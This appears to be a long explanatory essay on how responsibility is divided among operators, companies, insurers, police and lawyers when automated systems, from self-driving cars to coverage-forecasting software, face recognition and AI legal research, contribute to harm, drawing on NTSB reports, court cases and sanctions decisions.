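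The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | The car's response to her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | None |
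| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But whenever the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

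Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her until the second was over. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars might interfere and that the brakes could not handle commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But a British research centre's track test also found that the system would avoid a dummy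 or greatly reduce the car's speed.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input from her. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

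There is therefore a stronger case for blaming Vasquez than for blaming the benefits clerk. She could see the road, she had time to act, and she was breaking a company rule against using a phone. But Uber had made her job harder. When she started training, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both tasks to one person so that it could run more cars.

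Uber also knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 doing so in the eleven months to February 2018 and dismissed nine. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. She had completed the same route 73 times while monitoring the software as it drove, the kind of task Bainbridge had warned about.

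The NTSB gave the "probable cause" as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced, as contributing causes. Like the news coverage that Elish criticised, this order puts the operator first and the organisation second. However, the NTSB also described Vasquez's distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a reliable machine too little, and many of its findings concern Uber. The NTSB does not assign blame, and American law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

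The changes Uber made afterwards suggest that it could have reduced the risk earlier. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

### Why only the operator faced charges

Prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber on what Jones Day (2019), a law firm, describes as a public safety campaign. To avoid a conflict of interest, they asked the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County, Sheila Polk, to decide on charges. In a March 2019 letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons for this conclusion, which came eight months before the NTSB finished its report.

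In her letter, Polk also returned the case to Maricopa County, because the conflict ended once Uber was cleared. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". After that, the criminal investigation focused on Vasquez.

One possible reason is that her conduct was easier to prove. Prosecutors had video of her looking away from the road. To convict Uber over Herzberg's death, they would probably have had to show that people with authority at the company were criminally careless. Different people may have chosen the braking delay, the single operator and the infrequent checks.

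Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). LAist reports that her offence was a felony that could later become a misdemeanour.

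The company paid the family and the operator got a criminal record, but no court decided how much each was at fault.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury decided a case about Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls a car's speed while the driver supervises. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

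Benavides's estate and Angulo argued that Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep drivers attentive. They also criticised its name. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that no driver-assistance system could have prevented the crash. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash.

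In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's compensatory damages as $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Together these make $42.6 million, which is 33% of the total, so the jury must have valued the whole loss at about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

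| | McGee | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fault | 67% | 33% |
| Share of the compensation | $86.4 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| What the judgment orders them to pay | Nothing | $242.6 million |

Tesla's share of the compensation is about half of McGee's, as expected under comparative fault. Tesla owes more overall because the jury awarded punitive damages against it alone. Punitive damages depend on how badly a particular defendant behaved, so a court does not divide them by share of fault. McGee had already settled a separate case with the victims, so he was not a defendant at the trial and owes nothing under this judgment.

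The victims do not get McGee's $86.4 million from Tesla either. For that part of their loss, they have only what he paid in his settlement, which may be much less because few drivers have that much money or insurance. When a jury puts most of the fault on an individual, much of the victims' loss can therefore go uncompensated unless punitive damages make up the difference.

It also matters that the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School notes that in most fatal Autopilot crashes, the person who died was the driver. If McGee had died and his family had sued Tesla, the same division of fault would have left them with nothing in most American states, where a victim who is mostly at fault cannot recover damages. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking, the jury found Tesla not at fault, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla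 to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

### The appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued, among other things, that references to statements about Autopilot by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Before the trial, Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of the judgment, according to Electrek (2026).

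Tesla's appeal is pending. Four business groups set out the case for Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They write that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time. According to the brief, buyers in 2019 did not expect any of the three features that the victims said were missing:

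- a limit on where drivers can use Autopilot
- a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

The groups warn that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding others, which could discourage companies from offering any. They also argue that some extra features have drawbacks. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane might brake unnecessarily and be hit by the car behind.

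That objection is reasonable only for the third feature. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that watched the driver's eyes and worked only on mapped highways. The NTSB had also recommended in 2017, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, that Tesla and five other carmakers find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. So the technology existed and Tesla knew about the risk, although most carmakers did not yet offer these features.

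McGee's use of the accelerator is a better argument for Tesla. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, he could still have pressed the pedal and driven through the intersection. The victims' case is stronger if he bent down for his phone only because Autopilot was on. Nobody can observe what he would have done without it, which helps explain why a jury could blame him for most of the harm and Tesla for some of it.

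The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). They want the appeals court to reverse the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court based that limit on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to $127.8 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million, which is still more than McGee's share.

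Most other lawsuits over Tesla's self-driving features have been settled or dismissed before trial. A settlement gets a family money sooner and spares it the risk of losing. But it usually leaves no public finding about who was at fault, so other drivers and courts get little guidance.

### A driver who overrode the car

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver, Michael Butler, told investigators that the car had been driving itself and that he had "passed out". He had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is more advanced than Autopilot but still requires the driver to supervise it.

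The car's data support Tesla's account that Butler overrode the system. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports preliminary findings that he pressed the accelerator all the way down before the crash and that the car was going over 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that, according to court records, nobody pressed the brake and the car had no mechanical problems. Investigators also found searches on Butler's phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid". Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter in July.

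If Butler deliberately sped up because he found the system too slow, it is fair to blame him. A person who overrides a safer machine is not a moral crumple zone. But the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. If Butler lost consciousness anyway, he was no longer in control when his foot pressed the pedal, and he would deserve much less blame.

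ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) reports that Avila's family has sued both Tesla and Butler for negligence. The Benavides verdict shows that a driver's foot on the accelerator does not automatically clear the company. The family would still have to show that Tesla should have done something differently. They might argue that the car should have overridden a fully pressed accelerator when heading for a house. But a car that can override its driver may also override a correct command, such as accelerating out of a truck's way.

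### The school bus in Austin

A driverless car can also depend on a person who is not in it. Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves, but they can send questions to remote assistants when a situation is unclear. The assistants give the car information or advice but do not steer it.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus was flashing red lights and had extended its stop arms, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next:

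1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three other cars passed the bus.
3. The Waymo car asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The obvious explanation is human error, because the car stopped correctly and moved off after a person gave it a wrong answer. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, this was a real query, since a "Yes" would presumably have kept the car waiting.

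But a single careless assistant cannot explain all of the trouble Waymo's cars have had with school buses. The Austin school district had already reported several incidents since the start of the school year, and federal regulators had opened an investigation in October 2025. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. A month later, this car still needed a remote assistant to tell it whether a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms was a school bus with active signals. Two days after that, another Waymo car passed a school bus on a route for children with special needs.

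Waymo has also said that its software stays in control of the car and can reject an assistant's advice. If so, the "No" was advice that the software could have rejected. The software accepted it even though the car's sensors had given it enough reason to stop. A company that cites this power as a safeguard cannot easily blame the assistant alone when the software follows bad advice.

A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because the car may hit a child instead of just waiting unnecessarily and annoying the drivers behind it. Waymo could therefore have required a second person to confirm a "No", much as the EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm some identifications of faces. It could also have programmed the car to wait until the bus moved or pulled in its stop arms.

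To judge the assistant fairly, investigators need to know what the assistant's screen showed and how long the assistant had to answer. The video might have been unclear, or the assistant might have seen four cars pass the bus and assumed its signals were off. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were not Waymo's, so human drivers made the same mistake or ignored the law. This makes the assistant's error easier to understand, but it is a weak excuse for a company that promises safer driving than people manage.

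### Moving responsibility to a company

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to accept responsibility for how a self-driving car drives before the government authorises the car. This company, typically the manufacturer or the software developer, is called the "authorised self-driving entity". The car must also be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it.

The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, prosecutors cannot charge her with offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. She is still responsible for things like insurance, and she must take over if the car signals her to. The car must give her enough time to do so, but if she ignores the signal, she becomes responsible for the driving again when the time runs out.

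Some cars, such as robotaxis carrying only passengers, will have no user-in-charge. A licensed operator must oversee their journeys and deal with any problems. If the Austin incident had happened under these rules, the regulator would have looked first to the companies, not to the remote assistant.

The Act lets the regulator fine a company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend its authorisation, but does not make the company guilty of dangerous driving. A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds important information, and its senior managers can also face prosecution. Under a 2018 law, an injured person can claim from the car's insurer without proving that the software was defective, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

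The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, but it would not cover most of the crashes described here. Vasquez was supervising a test car that could not yet drive safely without her. McGee and Butler were using systems that required a driver's attention, so they would still count as drivers. The Act restricts marketing that could make people think such a car drives itself. But a carmaker can still leave responsibility with its customers by selling a system that does nearly all the driving without ever applying for authorisation.

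## What happens when an insurer or police force says a human made the decision?

After a crash, a car's data can show who pressed which pedal. When an insurer stops paying for someone's care or the police arrest the wrong man, the only evidence that a person made the decision may be a signature. Lawsuits in both fields have examined what people did before they signed.

### A forecast of how long a patient will need care

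Medicare is the American public health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Many get it through private plans called Medicare Advantage, and UnitedHealth sells more of these than any other company. If a member needs to stay in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital, the insurer decides during that stay how long it will keep paying. UnitedHealth manages these stays through naviHealth, a company it bought in 2020, which uses a program called nH Predict.

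The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). It takes account of the patient's cognition, mobility and ability to manage daily activities (Becker’s, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). It then estimates how many days the patient will stay, how much she will recover and where she will go next.

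In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company describes what its staff do with the forecast:

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses it to plan the patient's discharge and to help set a date for reviewing her case.
2. On that date, the coordinator collects records from the nursing facility. She can approve more days but cannot refuse them.
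3. If she cannot tell whether the patient still needs the care, she refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Only a medical director can end the coverage.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family says UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, so they paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota and want to do so on behalf of all affected members. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that some of them paid up to $70,000.

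| | The plaintiffs' account | UnitedHealth's account |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast | Dictates when coverage ends | Helps staff plan discharge and schedule reviews |
| Care coordinators | Face discipline or dismissal if they depart from it | Use their own clinical judgment |
| Physicians | Do not make a real decision about each patient | Decide each case on Medicare's criteria, without relying on the forecast |

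naviHealth's internal documents give the plaintiffs' account some support. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, cites reporting by the news site STAT that naviHealth set a 2023 target to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast. For a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. The target may have applied to an average over many patients, but a coordinator would then have had to offset every long stay with shorter ones.

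Both accounts could be partly true. Suppose the program forecasts a 17-day stay, so the coordinator schedules a review for day 16. She knows her manager compares her patients' stays with the forecasts, so she refers a borderline case to a physician instead of approving another week. The physician reads the records without ever seeing the forecast and ends the coverage. A human made that decision, but the forecast influenced its timing and whether the case reached a physician at all.

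In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the plaintiffs also cite a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth refused 8.7% of claims for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase fits their account but does not prove it. The software may explain only part of the increase, because naviHealth's own staff also began to do some of the review and care management for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019.

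### Why the contract claims survived

Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), because federal standards for Medicare Advantage override state laws on the same subject. To decide whether UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith, for example, Tunheim would have had to judge whether using nH Predict was reasonable, and federal rules already govern how insurers make coverage decisions.

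The two remaining claims concern a promise in UnitedHealth's policy documents, which told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care and did not mention AI. A court can compare that promise with what the company did without deciding how much care anyone needed. The case is therefore about who made the decisions, and in principle UnitedHealth could win even if its physicians ended many stays too early, as long as the physicians really decided.

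The promise does not specify how long a physician must spend on a case or how much a forecast may influence the people who prepare it. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar question in the SCHUFA case, where it treated a credit score as the decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

In its *Letter from Defendants* (2025), UnitedHealth Group argued that federal law should override the contract claims too, because the wording follows a Medicare regulation. Judge Tunheim refused to reconsider, but he limited the claims to breaches of the policy documents.

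Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from completing the four-level appeals process that members must normally finish before suing. None of them had done so. They alleged that UnitedHealth sent a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that came close to the final level so that nobody could finish. At this stage he had to assume the allegations were true, and if they were, further appeals would have been futile.

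In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers:

- internal analyses of nH Predict and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions
- policies and training on care in nursing facilities since 2017, before UnitedHealth used the program
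- savings that UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth
- how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors
- the work of its internal AI review board.

Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to produce the program's source code, data or rules. This makes sense in a case about who made the decisions, because a coordinator's performance review may reveal more about that than the code. But without that material, the case may never show how accurate the forecasts are. Elkins also left for later the main dispute, which is whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

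In the latest filings, the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the review process they had been promised (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth wants to rely on the "filed-rate doctrine", which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that companies have filed with a regulator. Elkins allowed it to add this defence in September 2026 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). If the defence succeeds, it could block a claim for overpaid premiums even if UnitedHealth broke its promise.

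*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets a timetable under which the case will be ready for trial in December 2027 at the earliest, four years after it began, and later extensions may delay it. Two of the patients who were suing in their own names, Carol Clemens and William Hull, have died, and their estates have replaced them.

### What the "90% error rate" means

The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit allege that patients win more than 90% of their appeals against claim denials. News reports and social media posts often describe this as a 90% error rate, but Potter reports that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If 100,000 patients receive a denial, about 200 appeal and 180 win, and nobody has checked the other 99,800 denials.

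Those 200 patients are not a random sample. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the other denials may be wrong less often. But patients who are very ill or have no family to help them may not appeal even when their cases are strong.

Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023 show how much this matters. Potter reports that they made nearly 50 million decisions on requests for approval in advance, and refused 3.2 million. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, or 384,000, and won more than 80% of those appeals, or about 307,000. The share of refusals that were wrong depends on what one assumes about the 2.8 million that nobody appealed:

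| If the refusals nobody appealed were wrong | Wrong refusals | Share of all refusals | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.3 million | 10% | 0.6% |
| 40% of the time | 1.4 million | 45% | 2.9% |
| 80% of the time, like the appealed ones | 2.6 million | 80% | 5.1% |

The same 80% success rate on appeal could therefore mean that anywhere from 0.6% to 5.1% of all decisions were wrong, or slightly more if the refusals nobody appealed were wrong more often than the others. The table also leaves out requests that insurers approved by mistake, since nobody appeals those.

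A successful appeal also does not always mean that the first decision was careless. A doctor may send records that the insurer had not seen, and the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth paid some claims to keep those claims out of court. None of these figures measures the accuracy of nH Predict's forecasts, which would require comparing the predicted number of days with the number each patient needed.

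The reversals still count against UnitedHealth's defence. If a physician carefully reviewed every denial, it is hard to explain why the next reviewer would disagree nine times out of ten.

### Signing without reading

At Cigna, another large insurer, a physician's signature could mean very little review. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that a Cigna system called PxDx picked out claims for tests and treatments that did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and that Cigna's doctors then rejected them in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The benefits clerk has three minutes per file.

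Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it was mostly used for cheap, routine procedures that patients had already had. Refusing to pay for such a procedure is less dangerous than ending someone's rehabilitation, but it could still leave the patient with the bill. Some patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and Potter lists the case among those that insurers were still defending in September 2026.

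Automation bias cannot explain 1.2 seconds per claim, because nobody can even consider a medical claim in that time.

Several states have since passed laws on who must make these decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* mentions California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. Under this law, only a physician or another qualified health professional can refuse care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's software must also use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about a group. Texas has barred insurers' reviewers from using automated systems, even in part, to make refusals. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such refusal personally and use independent judgment.

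A physician can satisfy a signature requirement by following software that uses only data on how long similar patients stayed, without assessing the individual patient. The California rule on group data addresses this problem. But none of the three laws sets a minimum time per case, so a regulator would need an insurer's internal records to tell whether physicians reviewed cases or just signed them in batches.

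These laws probably would not have helped Lokken. Tunheim's reasons for dismissing the state-law claims suggest that federal standards would also override a state law on how Medicare Advantage insurers make coverage decisions. The federal rules do require insurers to consider a patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes.

### Medicare's own trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, used to require advance approval for very few services. In January 2026, it began a trial in six states that requires approval for 13 more, such as spinal injections for back pain, because the government considers them prone to fraud or misuse. Technology companies use AI to screen the requests, and a clinician must make any decision to refuse one.

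Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma. Every few months, he drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for a spinal injection. In February, he arrived and learned that he now needed approval, so he had to go home and come back about a month later. The two trips took ten hours of driving. His clinic then asked him to come in again to fill out a form about how he felt, and he did not go.

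No clinician refused Curry's injection, so a rule about who may refuse care could not have protected him. Doctors and patients in other states also complained to Tahir about errors and red tape. These complaints show what can go wrong, but not how often, or how much fraud the trial prevents.

The companies' pay creates another risk, because they receive a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for services they consider unnecessary. A clinician at such a company can make each decision herself and still know that her employer earns more when she refuses, much as a naviHealth coordinator may have known about the 1% target.

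### From "investigative lead" to arrest

Police forces that use face recognition often tell officers to treat a match as a lead they must confirm. In the Detroit arrest that Green discusses, a series of people had the chance to stop the mistake, and none did.

In October 2018, a thief took watches worth $3,800 from a Detroit shop. The Michigan State Police searched a photo database with a blurry image from the shop's security video, and the software matched it with an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. The New York Times reported in June 2020 that the document sent to the Detroit police carried a warning in capital letters that the match was "an investigative lead only" and not grounds for an arrest.

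A detective then put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She had seen the thief only on video. She picked Williams, and the detective used her identification to get an arrest warrant. In January 2020, officers handcuffed Williams in front of his wife and daughters, then held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the image from the video, he held it next to his face to show them it was someone else.

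The line-up added much less evidence than it seemed to. Face-recognition software searches for the face that looks most like the thief's, so an innocent man it finds is likely to resemble the thief more than the other five people in the line-up. The contractor also compared the photos with her memory of the same video the software had used, so she was repeating its comparison without any new evidence.

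A line-up cannot make up for a very unreliable lead. In 2020 James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers used it alone. Suppose he was right and detectives held a line-up for each of 100 matches. The culprit would be missing from 96 of them. If witnesses picked the suspect in 10% of those, they would identify about ten innocent people. If they picked the culprit in 60% of the other four, they would identify two or three guilty ones. About 80% of the people identified would then be innocent, even though each had both a match and a witness against them. The 10% and 60% are invented for illustration, and Craig's estimate was rough.

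A similar mistake happened in New York in 2025. In February, a delivery man exposed himself to a woman in a Manhattan building. The police ran an image from a security video through face-recognition software, which returned several possible matches, including Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert. The report again warned that a match was not grounds for an arrest. The woman picked Trevis Williams from a photo line-up, and officers arrested him in April. In August, The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. His phone's location data put him miles away at the time of the incident.

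This witness had seen the culprit herself, so her identification should have been more reliable than the Detroit contractor's. But a photo of a face does not show height. The officers had her description and could have compared it with Williams's height before arresting him.

### Who accepted the blame

After the Detroit arrest, NEC, which supplied part of the software, told The New York Times that a match alone could not positively identify someone. Craig blamed poor detective work. Both were partly right, because the detective had ignored a clear warning. But the system they described was safe only if detectives looked for evidence beyond the match, and the police force had not made sure that they did.

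Robert Williams sued Detroit and its police, and they settled in 2024 for $300,000, so no court decided how much of the fault lay with the detective, the police force or the software. Under the settlement, the police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face-recognition match and a line-up that followed from it. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold such a line-up. A court could enforce these rules for four years.

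The New York police said they never arrest anyone based on face recognition alone. This was true of Trevis Williams's arrest, since a witness had identified him, just as it may be true that a physician signs every denial at UnitedHealth. The case against Williams ended in July 2025 without a ruling on whether the police were at fault.

### What the human check added

The human check had a better chance of working in insurance. A medical director can read a patient's records and learn, for example, that an infection has slowed her recovery, which a forecast made at the start of her stay could not take into account. If the director ends coverage anyway, the patient can appeal, and many patients who appeal win. The main risks are that the director does not read the records, or that targets and review dates have already pushed the case towards a refusal.

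In both arrests, the check was a witness's choice from a photo line-up that included the innocent man only because the software had selected him. The detectives could have looked for other evidence, such as a suspect's height or whereabouts, but a confident witness made this seem unnecessary. An arrested man also cannot appeal before he goes to jail, where Trevis Williams spent more than two days.

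The organisations' statements about human judgment also had different legal effects. UnitedHealth told its members that people would make the decisions, so members could sue it for breaking that promise. The warnings on the face-recognition reports were instructions to the police and gave neither man a contract to enforce, but they made it easy for everyone else to blame the detective.

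## When does the professional or employee who used the AI carry the blame?

After Robert Williams's arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed the detective who had relied on a face-recognition match. Judges have also blamed lawyers who relied on AI, and blaming them is easier to defend. Language models sometimes invent court cases, complete with names, dates and quotations, and some lawyers have cited these hallucinated cases in court.

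### Why courts punish the lawyer

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It listed 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

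Some of these decisions contain only a warning, so the total includes decisions that punished no one. The total also doesn't show how often lawyers who use AI make this mistake, because nobody knows how many use it without trouble.

The vendor rarely appears in these decisions. Under Rule 11 of the American federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law behind it. The vendor certifies nothing to the court, so the judge only has to decide whether the lawyer checked, not whether the product was defective. A lawyer who wanted the vendor to share the cost would have to sue it separately, and the vendor's disclaimers would probably make that suit hard to win.

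The check is also easy. A lawyer with access to a legal database can usually find out within a few minutes whether a case exists. If a brief cites 20 cases and each takes three minutes to look up, she needs an hour. The benefits clerk would have needed 25 hours to check one day's files. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer, but reading cases is part of what clients pay lawyers for.

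Lawyers have also had plenty of warning. A New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty over invented cases in June 2023, and later decisions made the problem widely known. Buying a specialised product doesn't remove the risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better, but at those rates a lawyer who checks will keep finding errors, which gives her more reason to go on checking than a reviewer who sees one error in a thousand outputs.

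Judges seem to expect more of lawyers than of people who represent themselves. Charlotin's database entries for 23 April to 6 May 2026 include 15 cases in which a lawyer had used AI and 25 in which people were representing themselves. The database lists a monetary penalty in seven of the lawyers' cases and in none of the others. This difference makes sense if blame depends on what someone could have been expected to know, though two weeks is a short period and some of the people without a lawyer may have had little money to pay a fine.

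The decisions are much less informative about vendors. By Vaquill AI's count, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers. If one product were producing far more fake cases than its competitors, that might never be visible in these records.

### When the supervisor pays too

Some lawyers have tried to pass the blame to someone more junior. In 2023, a Colorado lawyer falsely blamed a legal intern for invented cases. The lawyer was suspended for a year and a day, but the disciplinary judge put most of the suspension on hold. In a case described by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a partner blamed the contract lawyer who had written the brief and the junior lawyer who was supposed to supervise that contract lawyer. The court sanctioned the partner anyway, because lawyers can't delegate the duty to make sure that the briefs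 they sign are sound.

In April 2026, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang sanctioned Lenden Webb, the managing partner of a law firm, in *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a lawsuit separate from Derek Mobley's case against Workday. Kang had already sanctioned Katherine Cervantes, the lawyer at Webb's firm who failed to check her citations. He wrote that a supervising lawyer should "at minimum" read all pleadings and check their citations. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) calls the case apparently rare, because Webb's main offence was failing to oversee another lawyer. Webb had to pay $1,001 and take training in supervision and the ethical use of AI, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Rules Senior Lawyers Liable for AI-related Errors by Junior Staff*.

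The fine is small, but it gives a managing partner a personal reason to set up a checking procedure. Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a New York appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $8,000 and the firm itself to pay $2,500.

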